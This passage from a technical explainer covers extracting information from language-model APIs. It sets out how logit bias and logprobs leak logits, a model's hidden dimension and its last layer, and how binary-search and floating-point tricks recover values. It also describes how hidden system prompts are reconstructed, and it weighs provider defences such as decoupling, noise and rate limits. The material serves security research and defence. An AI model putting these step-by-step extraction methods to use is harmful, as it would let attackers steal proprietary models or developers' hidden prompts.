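p = 1 − exp(y − y′)

If the customer forbids "midnight", the probability of "time" rises from 84.4% to 95.3%. The ratio of the two is 0.886, so "midnight" originally had a probability of 11.4%. Forbidding a token works like the earlier method, but with a bias negative enough to eliminate the token instead of a bias of −1, and it also leaks one logit per request. A block-list therefore doesn't remove the need to separate the two features.

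A provider could also limit how many requests with logit bias a customer can make for the same prompt. To measure the hidden dimension h, the attacker needs logits for more than h tokens on each prompt. In the toy model with a hidden dimension of two, an attacker who could see only the logits for tokens a and b would have a list of two numbers for each prompt. Two such lists can usually be combined to make any other, whether the hidden dimension is 2 or 2,000, so the attacker would learn nothing about it.

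Carlini and colleagues propose limiting requests per prompt to one fifth of a chosen dimension, because each request to an API that lists the top five tokens reveals at most five logits. To conceal any hidden dimension up to 8,192, for example, the provider would allow 1,638 requests. If the API listed 20 tokens, the limit would have to fall to about 409.

They also see serious problems with this defence. The provider can't base the limit on the model's real hidden dimension, because an attacker who found the limit would know the dimension. The provider has to keep a record of every customer's prompts. An attacker can open many accounts and divide the requests among them, so the provider has to count requests across all customers, which creates its own privacy risk.

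### Noise and rounding

A provider can leave the settings unchanged and add noise, a small random number, to each logit. In the toy model, the third singular value is 0 because the third list of logits is an exact combination of the first two. Noise makes this relation only approximate, so the third singular value rises. The attacker can no longer determine the hidden dimension once the noise is about as large as the weakest real direction.

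The noise has to be the same each time a customer repeats a prompt. If the API drew new random numbers for every request, an attacker could send the same request 100 times and average the answers, which would reduce the noise to a tenth.

Carlini and colleagues ran preliminary tests of this defence by adding random noise to logits they already had, keeping it the same across requests for the same prompt, and extracting the last layer again. They compared the result with the true matrix for GPT-2, and with the matrix they had extracted without noise for OpenAI's ada and babbage. This measures how much the noise hinders the attacker, but they did not test how much it harms other users. An error of 0.1 in one logit changes the odds between that token and another by about a tenth, which could matter to a developer who accepts or rejects labels according to their probability. The experiments therefore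 don't identify a level of noise that would stop the attack and still leave the logprobs useful.

Quantization rounds each weight so that it can be stored in fewer bits, which also adds a little noise to the logits. Many providers already do this to save memory. But the noise did not protect LLaMA 7B, whose hidden dimension was as easy to recover from the 8-bit and 4-bit versions as from the 16-bit version.

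They do not find this surprising, since rounding to 8 or 4 bits generally has little effect on a model's performance. The structure of the last layer also helps explain it. Rounding slightly changes the matrix W, but the matrix still has h columns. Its product with a hidden vector is still a combination of those columns, so the rank still stops growing at h. Deliberate noise works differently because the provider adds it after the multiplication, where it can point in any direction.

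### Changing the model

Two further proposals change the last layer. In the first, the provider gives a finished model a false hidden dimension by adding extra columns to W and extra random entries to every hidden vector. Carlini and colleagues choose new columns that are at right angles to the original ones, small enough to have no real effect on the model's predictions, and large enough to look genuine.

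The toy model's W has the columns (1, 0, 1, 2) and (0, 1, 1, −1). A provider could add a third column, (−0.1, −0.1, 0.1, 0), which is at right angles to both, and give each prompt's hidden vector a random third entry. If that entry is 0.7 for prompt 1, the logits change from (1, 2, 3, 0) to (0.93, 1.93, 3.07, 0). Because the entry differs for each prompt, the logit lists vary in three directions instead of two, and the attacker concludes that the hidden dimension is 3. Carlini and colleagues used this method to make GPT-2 Small, which has 768 hidden dimensions, look as if it had 1,024.

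Here too, the random entries should stay the same when a customer repeats a prompt. If they changed, an attacker with two complete lists for the same prompt could subtract one from the other. The real part would cancel, leaving only the part from the false columns. Repeating this for many prompts would show how many false columns there are.

This defence protects the model's size better than it protects the layer. The attacker's recovered matrix still contains the directions of the original W, mixed with meaningless ones. The defence also adds computation for every token, because the last multiplication in the GPT-2 example becomes a third larger.

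The second proposal replaces the last layer with two layers separated by a nonlinear function. The first layer turns the h entries of the hidden vector into t numbers, and the second turns those into logits. Because of the nonlinear function, a combination of hidden vectors does not necessarily produce the same combination of logits, so h no longer limits the rank.

Carlini and colleagues say t must be larger than the vocabulary size. A smaller t would hide h, but the final step would still be an ordinary matrix multiplication, so an attacker could measure t and recover the second layer instead. Making t this large requires much more computation. For a model with a hidden dimension of 1,536, like babbage-002, and a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, the second layer alone would need roughly 10 billion weights, about 65 times as many as W. The provider would also have to train the model with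 the new layers, whereas it can add false columns after training.

Decoupling looks attractive beside these alternatives because it requires no change to the model, no record of past prompts and no loss of accuracy in the unbiased logprobs. Its weakness is that customers can still precisely control the generated text, which still depends on the hidden logits.

### What the documentation says in late 2026

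Customers can't get logprobs from OpenAI's GPT-6 models when reasoning is on. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, GPT-6 Astra has not supported logprobs since its release on 3 September 2026. Because GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol always reason, customers can't get logprobs from them at all. OpenAI does let developers switch reasoning off on GPT-6.1 Terra, which it released on 26 October.

OpenAI gives no security reason for this restriction, but the restriction withholds more from an attacker than decoupling does. Decoupling now matters mainly for older models and for requests with reasoning turned off.

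The status of logit bias is less clear. OpenAI's general reference for the chat API still describes it, but does not mention that it doesn't affect the logprobs. Elsewhere, the reference warns that support for settings can differ between models, especially newer reasoning models. The GPT-6 guide doesn't list logit bias among the settings that developers must remove, but it doesn't confirm that the models accept it. The changelog entry for GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, which OpenAI released on 17 November, mentions neither logit bias nor logprobs.

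A model may also behave differently from its documentation. In the thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, developers tested several earlier models, some of them with reasoning off. On GPT-5.1, one developer could get logprobs for up to five of the most likely tokens. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 returned the logprob of the generated token, but gave a server error when the developer asked for a list of two or more top tokens. Another developer later got a list of 20 from GPT-5.4, while GPT-5.4 mini still failed. The errors suggest a fault rather than a new restriction, because they were general, and OpenAI's API has a specific error message for models that do not support logprobs.

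The evidence for Google and Anthropic is older and may be out of date. Google has recommended logprobs to developers using its Gemini API, but its alternative interface, which accepts requests written for OpenAI's API, was more limited. A developer in *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs* requested Gemini 2.0 Flash's logprobs through that interface and got an error because the field did not exist. This suggests that Google had not built the feature into the interface, and isn't evidence of a security rule. Anthropic did not offer logit bias in March 2024.

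| Models | Logit bias | Logprobs | Date of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | Not mentioned in the model guide | Not available, because reasoning is always on | Late 2026 |
| OpenAI: GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Not mentioned in the model guide | Only with reasoning off | Late 2026 |
| OpenAI: GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Not mentioned in the release note | Not mentioned in the release note | November 2026 |
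| OpenAI: chat API in general | −100 to 100, but support varies by model | Up to 20 tokens, but support varies by model | Late 2026 |
| Google: Gemini | Limited in requests that also use logprobs (2024) | In Google's own interface, but not in the OpenAI-compatible one (Gemini 2.0) | 2024 and the Gemini 2.0 period |
| Anthropic: Claude | Not offered | Unclear | March 2024 |

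## What logit bias still reveals when logprobs are disconnected

After OpenAI disconnected logit bias from logprobs in March 2024, customers could no longer use the bias to choose which logprobs they saw. But they could still add a bias to a token and see which token the model produced. An attacker can work out every logit from the tokens produced this way, up to a constant shared by all the logits. *Language Model Inversion* (Morris, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) had already described this method when OpenAI made the change.

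### Finding the bias that changes the answer

At temperature 0, the software always picks the token with the highest logit. In the three-token example, "time" has a logit of 4 and "dream" has a logit of 1. A bias of 2 raises "dream" to 3, and the output is still "time". A bias of 4 raises it to 5, and the output becomes "dream". The output changes when the bias passes 3, which is the gap between the two logits.

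The same holds for any token. If r is the most likely token without a bias, token i wins once

zᵢ + b > zᵣ

so the smallest bias b that makes it win is zᵣ − zᵢ. Before the restriction, the attacker calculated this difference from two logprobs.

The attacker can use binary search to find the bias at which the answer changes, halving the range with each request. Suppose the gap lies between 0 and 100, the largest bias OpenAI allows, and the attacker wants to know it to within 0.01. The attacker first tries a bias of 50. If the model returns "dream", the gap is below 50 and the attacker tries 25 next. If it returns "time", the gap is above 50 and the attacker tries 75.

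| Request | Bias on "dream" | Answer | The gap lies between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | dream | 0 and 50 |
| 2 | 25 | dream | 0 and 25 |
| 5 | 3.125 | dream | 0 and 3.125 |
| 6 | 1.5625 | time | 1.5625 and 3.125 |
| 10 | 3.0273 | dream | 2.9297 and 3.0273 |
| 14 | 2.9968 | time | 2.9968 and 3.0029 |

After 13 requests the range is 100/2¹³, or 0.012, which is still too wide. The 14th request narrows it to 0.006. In general, narrowing a range B to a precision ε takes log₂(B/ε) requests, rounded up.

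Morris and colleagues avoid some of these requests by starting with a small bias and doubling it until the token ranks first. For "dream", biases of 1, 2 and 4 show that the gap is below 4, and nine more requests narrow the range to less than 0.01, for a total of 12. If a token is more than 100 below the top one, an attacker can also lower the top tokens with negative biases. Carlini and colleagues didn't do this because, with their prompts, all tokens were within 100 of the top one in nearly every model.

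The attacker can still use logprobs in a separate request. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) describes how this works on OpenAI's API. The attacker first reads the top token's logprob without any bias (−0.17 for "time"), then uses binary search to find the smallest bias that makes another token the top one (3 for "dream"). Subtracting that bias from the top token's logprob gives −3.17, the logprob of "dream" that the API would not show.

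This assumes that the customer can set the temperature to 0. At a temperature of 1, the probability of each answer changes gradually as the bias increases. If the bias on "dream" exceeds the gap by 0.01, "dream" is only 1% more likely than "time", so the attacker has to repeat the request many times and count the answers. By the usual formula for sampling error, measuring the gap to within about 0.01 takes about 40,000 answers instead of 14. The attack is therefore much harder on a model that ignores temperature and offers no other way to make its answers predictable, even if it accepts logit bias.

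### Searching for many logits at once

At 14 requests per token, a vocabulary of 100,000 takes 1.4 million requests per prompt, compared with 25,000 when the API showed biased logprobs. But OpenAI's API accepted biases on 300 tokens in the same request, and its answer compares all of them. If the model produces token k, the attacker knows that

zₖ + bₖ ≥ zⱼ + bⱼ

for every other token j. One answer therefore yields hundreds of inequalities.

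Suppose the gaps for "midnight" and "dream" are 2 and 3, but the attacker knows only that both lie between 0 and 10. To narrow these ranges, the attacker sets each token's bias to the middle of its remaining range in every request.

| Request | Bias on "midnight" | Bias on "dream" | Answer | What the attacker learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | midnight | The gap for "midnight" is at most 5, and no larger than the gap for "dream" |
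| 2 | 2.5 | 5 | dream | The gap for "dream" is at most 5, and at most 2.5 larger than the gap for "midnight" |
| 3 | 2.5 | 2.5 | midnight | The gap for "midnight" is at most 2.5 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 2.5 | time | The gap for "midnight" is at least 1.25 and the gap for "dream" at least 2.5 |

Four requests put "midnight" between 1.25 and 2.5 and "dream" between 2.5 and 5. Two separate searches with two requests each would have found the same range for "dream" but left "midnight" anywhere between 0 and 2.5. The advantage of the combined search grows with the number of tokens.

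The attacker can also chain inequalities together. If the gap for "midnight" is at most 2.5, and the gap for "dream" is at most 2.5 larger than that, then the gap for "dream" is at most 5. With 300 tokens there are many such chains, and the attacker wants the one with the smallest total. Carlini and colleagues find it with a standard shortest-path algorithm, the kind used to plan routes between towns. They estimate that this calculation takes no longer than waiting for the API's reply.

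Setting biases from the middle of each token's range makes the winning token easier to predict, so the attacker learns less from each answer. Tokens with wide ranges win often because their logits may lie far above the midpoint, while tokens whose logits the attacker already knows well rarely win because their logits can't be far above it.

Carlini and colleagues therefore choose biases that make the possible answers more equally likely. With 300 biased tokens there are 301 possible answers, so the original leader should win about once in 301 requests. If each biased token independently has a probability c of staying below the leader, all 300 do so with probability c³⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 1/301 gives c = 0.981. If every gap is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100, the right bias is about 1.9, compared with 50 under the midpoint method. A bias of 1.9 is enough for only about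 1.9% of the tokens to overtake the leader.

### What the restriction costs an attacker

Carlini and colleagues compared these methods with the attack that used biased logprobs.

| Method | Logprobs visible | Bits of precision | Requests per logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four logits per request | Top five | 23.0 | 0.25 |
| Binary search, one token at a time | None | 7.2 | 10 |
| Many tokens, biases at the midpoints | None | 15.7 | 5.4 |
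| Many tokens, balanced answers | None | 18.0 | 3.7 |

Balancing the answers made the attack more precise and reduced the number of requests it needed. Extraction is still possible without logprobs, but the best method needs about 15 times as many requests per logit as the original attack and recovers the logits somewhat less precisely. Carlini and colleagues summarise the increase as tenfold.

For a model with a hidden dimension of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 100,000, a complete list of logits for one prompt now takes 370,000 requests instead of 25,000. Measuring the hidden dimension takes about 62 million instead of 4.2 million, and recovering the last layer takes about 1.5 billion instead of 102 million. A provider that limits each customer's requests might well notice or slow an attack of that size. Carlini and colleagues used only the method with logprobs on OpenAI's models, because the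 others would have cost much more.

The restriction looks stronger if you count tokens instead of requests. Before it, attackers could force the model to write "the the the" and read four new logits with each word. This no longer works, because attackers now learn only from which word the model chooses, so they can't also force that choice. They also can't change the biases partway through an answer, because OpenAI's API applies one set of biases to the whole answer, as Hayase, Borevkovic and colleagues (2024) point out in *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation*.

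On gpt-3.5-turbo, a request with a one-word answer used about nine tokens. At 3.7 requests per logit, that is 33 tokens per logit, about 95 times the 0.35 used with long answers. Unless someone finds a way to use longer answers, measuring the hidden dimension of a GPT-3.5 model could cost closer to $19,000 than to the $2,000 that a tenfold increase implies. A company that trains large models could still afford that.

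### The fewest requests an attack could need

To work out how much further a cleverer attacker could reduce the number of queries, Carlini and colleagues compare the information in a list of logits with the information in an API response. Suppose every logit lies between 0 and B below the top one, and the attacker wants each to a precision of ε. Each logit then has B/ε distinguishable values, and picking out one of them takes log₂(B/ε) bits, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. If the logits for the n tokens in the vocabulary are independent, the whole list contains n · log₂(B/ε) bits.

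Each request returns one of n tokens, so it supplies at most log₂(n) bits. The attacker therefore needs at least

n · log₂(B/ε) / log₂(n)

requests. With a range of 100, a precision of 0.01 and a vocabulary of 100,000, each logit contains 13.3 bits and each answer supplies at most 16.6. The minimum is 0.8 requests per logit, or 80,000 for the list.

If the API accepts a bias on only 300 tokens at a time, practically only those 300 can win, and the denominator falls to log₂(300), or 8.2. The minimum becomes

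n · log₂(B/ε) / log₂(300)

which is 1.6 requests per logit in this example, twice as many as before. A lower limit on the number of biased tokens would raise the price further, but slowly. With 30 tokens, each answer would still supply up to 4.9 bits.

Carlini and colleagues' version of the formula gives a minimum of about 3 requests per logit for 18 bits of precision, not far below the 3.7 they achieved. For 23 bits, the precision of the original attack, the minimum is about 3.6. That is 14 times the 0.25 requests needed with logprobs, so better search strategies alone would not bring the number of requests back down to that level. Mitka (2024), in a bachelor's thesis also called *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, presents another algorithm that uses only logit bias and describes it as the new state of the art.

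The minimum depends on two assumptions about the logits, both doubtful for a real model. The first is that every value between 0 and B is equally likely. Carlini and colleagues instead expect most logits to cluster around a typical value. An attacker who knows the shape of the cluster can start each search near that value and needs fewer bits per logit.

The second assumption, that the logits are independent, is false because the model computes all 100,000 from a hidden vector with only a few thousand entries. An attacker who has already learned how the logits depend on each other can get far below the minimum.

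### Information collected before the restriction

An attacker with h complete lists of logits, where h is the model's hidden dimension, can use Finlayson and colleagues' shortcut to calculate any new list from about h of its logits.

This also works when the attacker can only measure gaps. In the toy model with four tokens and a hidden dimension of two, suppose the attacker has already collected the full lists for prompts 1 and 2. The top token for prompt 3 is b, so the attacker first rewrites the old lists relative to b.

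| Token | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | −1 | 2 | −4 (measured) |
| b | 0 | 0 | 0 (top token) |
| c | 1 | 3 | −1 (measured) |
| d | −2 | 4 | to be calculated |

By changing the biases on a and c, the attacker finds that they lie 4 and 1 below b. If the new list is x times the first plus y times the second, then

−x + 2y = −4

x + 3y = −1

The solution is x = 2 and y = −1, so the attacker gets a value of 2 × (−2) − 4 = −8 for d without having to put a bias on it. This is correct, since the logits of d and b for prompt 3 are −5 and 3.

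With four tokens, the shortcut saves one search out of three. With a vocabulary of 100,000 and a hidden dimension of 4,096, it saves about 96% of them. At 3.7 requests per logit, a new list takes about 15,000 requests instead of 370,000, or about 8 cents instead of $1.85 at the prices Finlayson and colleagues assumed in early 2024. The attacker would probably measure a few extra tokens, because small errors in the measured gaps also affect the calculated ones.

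Finlayson and colleagues underestimate how many requests the attack needs without logprobs. They estimate 800,000 requests per list for a vocabulary of 100,000, a range of 100 and a precision of one millionth. That is 100,000 times 8, the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of range to precision (10⁸). Binary search halves the range with each request, so the calculation needs the base-2 logarithm, 26.6, which gives about 2.7 million requests. Their estimate of $16,384 for enough lists to describe the whole output space should likewise be about $54,000. These figures assume a search of one token at a time, and balanced searches would cost much less.

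The shortcut limits what a provider gains by restricting features later, because an attacker who collected the first h lists while the old combination still worked can keep using them. The lists that Finlayson and colleagues gathered from gpt-3.5-turbo a few weeks before OpenAI's change were probably enough to calculate new outputs of that version.

The old lists remain useful until the provider changes the model's last layer. New hidden instructions, or further training that affects only the earlier layers, will change the logits for a given prompt but not the combinations of logits the model can produce. Retraining the whole model makes the lists obsolete. When Finlayson and colleagues tested outputs of Pythia-70M, a small open model, each output fitted only the version that had produced it, not the versions saved just before or after it in training.

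An attacker can use complete lists to recover a prompt that the provider or an app developer has hidden. Morris and colleagues trained a model to reconstruct prompts from the next-token probabilities of Meta's Llama-2 7B, and it recovered 27% of the test prompts exactly. A similar model given only a sample of the generated text recovered none. Much of the useful information seems to be in the probabilities of unlikely tokens, which APIs normally hide. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* uses the shortcut for the same purpose and assumes that the attacker obtains logprobs for only as many tokens as the model has hidden dimensions.

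### Tighter limits without disconnection

A provider might prefer to keep logit bias and logprobs connected and restrict each one more tightly. The hypothetical API that shows only the top token's logprob and allows only biases of 0 and −1 is an extreme case of this. It still leaks information, which follows directly from the definition of softmax.

Let S be the sum of the exponentials of all the logits, and let p be the hidden token's share of it, which is also its probability. A bias of −1 divides the hidden token's exponential by e, so its contribution falls from pS to pS/e. The new sum is

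S′ = S − pS + pS/e = S · [1 + (1/e − 1)p]

The top token's own logit, z, hasn't changed. Its logprob was y = z − log S and is now y′ = z − log S′. Subtracting the second from the first gives

y − y′ = log S′ − log S = log[1 + (1/e − 1)p]

The attacker can read both y and y′. Taking the exponential of each side and solving for p gives the formula used earlier:

p = [exp(y − y′) − 1] / [1/e − 1]

For any other bias b, the denominator becomes exp(b) − 1. The block-list formula is the special case where b is so negative that exp(b) is practically zero. No choice of permitted values stops the leak, because any nonzero bias changes the sum and therefore the visible logprob.

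A small bias makes the leak harder to measure. For a token with a probability of one in a million, a bias of −1 changes the top logprob by only 0.0000006. Rounding can hide a change that small, and most tokens in a vocabulary of 100,000 have a probability below one in 100,000, which is why the method has low precision.

When both features are tightened but still connected, the attack needs only one request per logit. The best attack on disconnected features needs 3.7, even though OpenAI's decoupled API gives customers far more freedom with each feature. The one-request attack fails on a decoupled API because y and y′ are always equal, so its formula gives zero. Disconnecting the features therefore protects the logits better here than tightening both, at least against an attacker who can accept low precision.

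### Rounding errors that reveal the shared constant

Every attack described so far leaves the logits' shared constant unknown. In exact arithmetic, no choice of biases can reveal it. *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* (Chen and Gong, 2026) shows that an attacker can still recover it, because computers round the result when they add a bias to a logit.

Suppose software that keeps four significant digits can represent steps of 0.001 between 1 and 10, but only steps of 0.01 from 10 upwards. One model has logits of 9 and 8 for two tokens, and another has 8.9 and 7.9, so both models give identical probabilities. The attacker adds 1 to the first token's logit and 2.004 to the second's.

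| Model | First token | Second token before rounding | Second token after rounding | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logits 9 and 8 | 10.00 | 10.004 | 10.00 | Tie |
| Logits 8.9 and 7.9 | 9.900 | 9.904 | 9.904 | Second token wins |

If the software breaks ties in favour of the first token, the two models give different answers, so the attacker can tell them apart. Real computers use binary digits, so the steps between representable numbers double in size at 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. Chen and Gong use biases to push logits across one of these thresholds and infer the original values from the resulting pattern of answers.

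If the attacker knows a narrow range that contains the logits and how the server does its arithmetic, 52 requests are enough to recover two logits exactly. Without such a narrow range, Chen and Gong needed about 119 requests on average. They tested the small open model Qwen3-0.6B on vLLM, SGLang and llama.cpp, three widely used programs for running language models, and succeeded on all 128 test prompts with each program.

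They also extracted the last layer of a tiny model, with a vocabulary of 512 and a hidden dimension of 64, from token choices alone. As in the 2024 attack, an unknown factor G remained. But the constants revealed a component shared by every row of W, which can't be recovered from the gaps between logits. This took about 14,300 token choices per prompt, almost all of them to measure the gaps and fewer than 2% to find the constant. The new technique does not reduce the number needed to measure the gaps, which is the older part of the attack.

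The constant is of limited use by itself, since it has no effect on the text or its probabilities. It is also unclear how often the attack would work on a commercial API. Chen and Gong ran all their tests on servers they controlled, with models of at most 4 billion parameters. When they changed the number of prompts the server processed together, the last digits of the logits changed. A busy provider may vary this number all the time, so those digits could keep changing during an attack.

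Occasional wrong answers are less of an obstacle. In a simulation that reversed 10% of the answers at random, an attacker who asked each question once almost always failed, but one who repeated the doubtful questions succeeded in 2,502 of 2,520 attempts, using about five times as many requests.

Providers can hide the constant by subtracting the largest logit from every logit before adding the bias. Both models in the example then have logits of 0 and −1. In Chen and Gong's tests, this removed every difference between models that differed only by a constant, and it did not change the token produced under any of 9,216 random sets of biases. The subtraction leaves the gaps between logits unchanged, so it gives no protection against binary search.

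### Older attacks on classifiers that return only labels

*Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) had already shown the same pattern with simpler models. It describes attacks on services that classify inputs and return a confidence score with each label. A linear classifier multiplies each input feature by a weight and adds up the results, so each confidence score gives the attacker one equation for the unknown weights. With as many equations as unknowns, the attacker can solve for all the weights.

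The obvious defence is to return the label without the score. The attacker can then use an older method by Lowd and Meek, which changes an input gradually until its label changes. The input then lies on the boundary between two categories, where the classifier's total is zero, so the attacker again has an equation. Raising a logit bias until the model picks another word works the same way.

For the classifiers that Tramèr and colleagues tested, this took about 2,050 queries on average, 50 times as many as with confidence scores. Another method trained a copy, queried the original where the copy was least certain, and retrained the copy. It needed 827 queries to match the original on more than 99% of inputs. For linear models with more than two categories, removing the scores raised the number of queries about a hundredfold, to 26,000 on average.

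These factors are larger than the 10 to 15 for logit bias, but they hardly mattered because the attacks were so cheap. Amazon charged $0.0001 per prediction, so 2,050 queries would have cost about 20 cents and 26,000 queries $2.60. The attack on small neural networks took about 108,000 queries, and Tramèr and colleagues doubted that it would save an attacker money over paying for the service.

More recent work tries to recover the weights of deeper networks from labels alone. It focuses on ReLU networks, whose units pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. The boundary between two labels bends wherever a unit switches on or off. By collecting points on these bends, an attacker can work out the unit's weights, except for the sign, which determines the side of the bend on which the unit is active.

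*Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024) reports the first practical success with this approach, but the attack takes too much computation to work on networks with many units. In 2025, other researchers found a method whose computation grows much more slowly with network size. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) then pointed out that units that are almost always active are an exception. The attacker rarely sees them switch, and finding a switch becomes exponentially harder in deeper layers. The paper proposes using neighbouring layers to help recover these units.

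*End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2026) is the first paper to complete the whole attack on trained networks. The attack determines the missing signs from points already collected, so this step usually needs no further queries. The target networks had 4 or 6 hidden layers of 16 units each and classified small images of digits or clothes. The copies gave the same label as the originals on over 98% of 100,000 inputs, though these inputs were random noise rather than images.

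These attacks do not work on commercial language models, which are much larger and contain other kinds of layers. Ito and colleagues also assume that the attacker knows the network's architecture and can send it any numbers as input. A language model accepts only whole tokens, so a customer can't move a prompt towards a boundary in tiny steps. Logit bias does allow tiny steps, but it acts after the last layer, so the search measures the model's final scores and not the weights of the layers that produce them.

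## What logprobs reveal without logit bias

After OpenAI stopped logit bias from affecting logprobs, customers could still read the unbiased logprobs of the 20 most likely tokens at every position. They could no longer choose which tokens those were, so the logprobs of most of the vocabulary stayed hidden.

In the three-token example, an API that lists two tokens always shows "time" and "midnight" after "Once upon a". Their probabilities add up to 95.8%, so "dream" must have the remaining 4.2%. This works only because one token is hidden. If the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and the API lists 20, the same subtraction gives only the combined probability of the other 99,980. The attacker also knows that none of them is more likely than the 20th token on the list.

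Sending more prompts doesn't supply the missing information. If the hidden dimension is 4,096, each new prompt adds a hidden vector with 4,096 unknown entries, while the list of top logprobs adds only 20 numbers. The attack on the last layer avoided this problem by measuring the same few thousand tokens for every prompt. In 2024, Finlayson and colleagues knew of no way to recover full outputs from an API without logit bias.

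### The number format of the logits

The list does reveal which number format the provider's software uses to store the logits, because each format can represent only some values. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*. Companies rarely disclose which formats they use.

| Format | Total bits | Bits for the digits after the first | Gap between neighbouring values just above 1 |
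|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 32 | 23 | 0.00000012 |
| FP16 | 16 | 10 | 0.00098 |
| BF16 | 16 | 7 | 0.0078 |
| FP8 E4M3 | 8 | 3 | 0.125 |
| FP8 E5M2 | 8 | 2 | 0.25 |

APIs usually return logprobs in FP32, whatever format the logits had. Each logprob is the token's logit minus a shared shift, w (log S in the earlier formulas). Because w has many digits, the logprobs look like ordinary FP32 numbers. But if the attacker adds w back to each logprob, every result is a value that the original format can represent.

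Suppose the software keeps two significant decimal digits, and three tokens have logits of 2.1, 1.4 and 0.35. Then w is 2.613, and the API returns −0.513, −1.213 and −2.263. The attacker tries adding different shifts to these values.

| Shift tried | Results | Do two digits suffice for all three? |
|---|---|---|
| 2.600 | 2.087, 1.387, 0.337 | No |
| 2.513 | 2.0, 1.3, 0.25 | Yes |
| 2.613 | 2.1, 1.4, 0.35 | Yes |
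| 3.513 | 3.0, 2.3, 1.25 | No |

Two of these shifts fit, so the attacker can't tell which one is right, but only the format matters here. No shift turns all three logprobs into one-digit numbers, so the software must keep at least two digits. With 20 logprobs instead of three, a finer format would rarely pass the two-digit test by chance.

Zhang and colleagues find the shift in milliseconds, whereas trying every possible FP32 shift would take hours. BF16 has only 65,536 values and the first token's logit must be one of them, so they have at most 65,536 candidate shifts to check against the other 19 logprobs. They test the coarsest format first and conclude that the logits are in FP32 if no coarser format fits. They allow an error of 0.00001 because the subtraction involves some rounding.

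To check the method, they rounded the logits of GPT-Neo-125M, a small open model, to each format. They mistook FP8 E4M3 for E5M2 in 11% of cases because a wrong shift happened to fit. Testing several prompts usually corrects the error. They then sent 100 prompts to each of ten commercial models.

| Format found | OpenAI models | Google models | Share of prompts that agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo | Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash-Lite | 100% for all five |
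| BF16 | GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, and GPT-4.1 with its mini and nano versions | None | 97% for GPT-4o, 98% for the nano version, 100% for the other three |

The BF16 results are stronger evidence than the FP32 results, because twenty FP32 logits would almost never all fit BF16 by chance. An FP32 result means only that none of the coarser formats fitted. If a provider stored logits in BF16 and then rescaled them in FP32 before softmax, the method would give an FP32 result. The apparent switch between GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o could therefore be a change in this rescaling step. Zhang and colleagues had no independent way to check their findings.

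The method also doesn't reveal the format of the weights, which may matter more to customers. A provider could round the weights to FP8 and still calculate the logits in BF16. In *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026), rounding the weights in all the linear layers of a 28-layer model to FP8 E4M3 changed the most affected logit by about 1.

The attack takes one request, one generated token and 20 logprobs. It doesn't use logit bias, so decoupling has no effect on it. It doesn't work on Cohere's API, which returns a logprob only for the generated token. Adding random noise to the logprobs would stop it, as long as the noise stays the same when a customer repeats a prompt. Zhang and colleagues consider the leak minor.

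### Recovering a hidden prompt

An app developer can put hidden instructions before every customer's message, and these instructions affect all the logits that follow. Morris and colleagues replaced one word with a synonym in each of 100 Wikipedia texts and compared the next-token probabilities before and after. When the changed word was far back in the text, the probabilities of likely tokens hardly changed, but those of unlikely tokens still differed slightly.

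"Language Model Inversion" reconstructed prompts from the probabilities of all 32,000 tokens in Llama 2's vocabulary at a single step. Reconstructions that used only the most likely tokens were poor until almost all tokens were included. A list of 20 tokens covers 0.06% of that vocabulary, so an attacker who relies on logprobs alone can't use this attack once logprobs and logit bias are decoupled.

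The 2025 follow-up, *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, uses the shortcut described earlier. Its method, PILS, therefore needs far fewer tokens at each step, which lets it use more steps of the answer. The table shows how many prompts to Llama 2 Chat each method recovered word for word.

| Method | Steps of the answer used | General instructions | Programming prompts |
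|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues, tuned version | 1 | 23.4% | 8.2% |
| PILS | 1 | 24.3% | 3.2% |
| PILS | 16 | 40.5% | 23.4% |
| PILS | 32 | 47.0% | 59.6% |
| PILS | 64 | 51.1% | 60.5% |

More steps help because part of the prompt often affects the model's answer only later on. Hidden system prompts, which app developers would most want to protect, were much harder to recover. On BLEU, which measures overlap in word sequences from 0 to 100, PILS scored 79 for general instructions but only 8 and 11 on two collections of system prompts. This is probably because developers train chat models not to repeat such instructions.

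PILS needs logprobs for the same set of tokens at each step, and the set must be slightly larger than the model's hidden dimension. For Llama 2 7B, whose hidden dimension is 4,096, that is about 65,600 logprobs over 16 steps. A decoupled API would return 320, for tokens that change from step to step. An attacker could still measure the missing logprobs with logit-bias searches, but at 3.7 requests per logit, this would take about 240,000 requests for one prompt. Decoupling therefore makes the attack expensive, but removing logit bias would block it.

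Neither change protects the prompt from attacks that use only text. In the same tests, an earlier text-only method recovered 21.1% of the general instructions exactly, almost as many as Morris and colleagues did with a full distribution. *PTP* (2026) trains a model on reversed text so it can work backwards from a response to the prompt. *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (2025) points out that attackers who want a system prompt can also collect many answers to their own questions. Someone trying to recover another user's prompt may see only one answer.

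### Recognising a model from its logprobs

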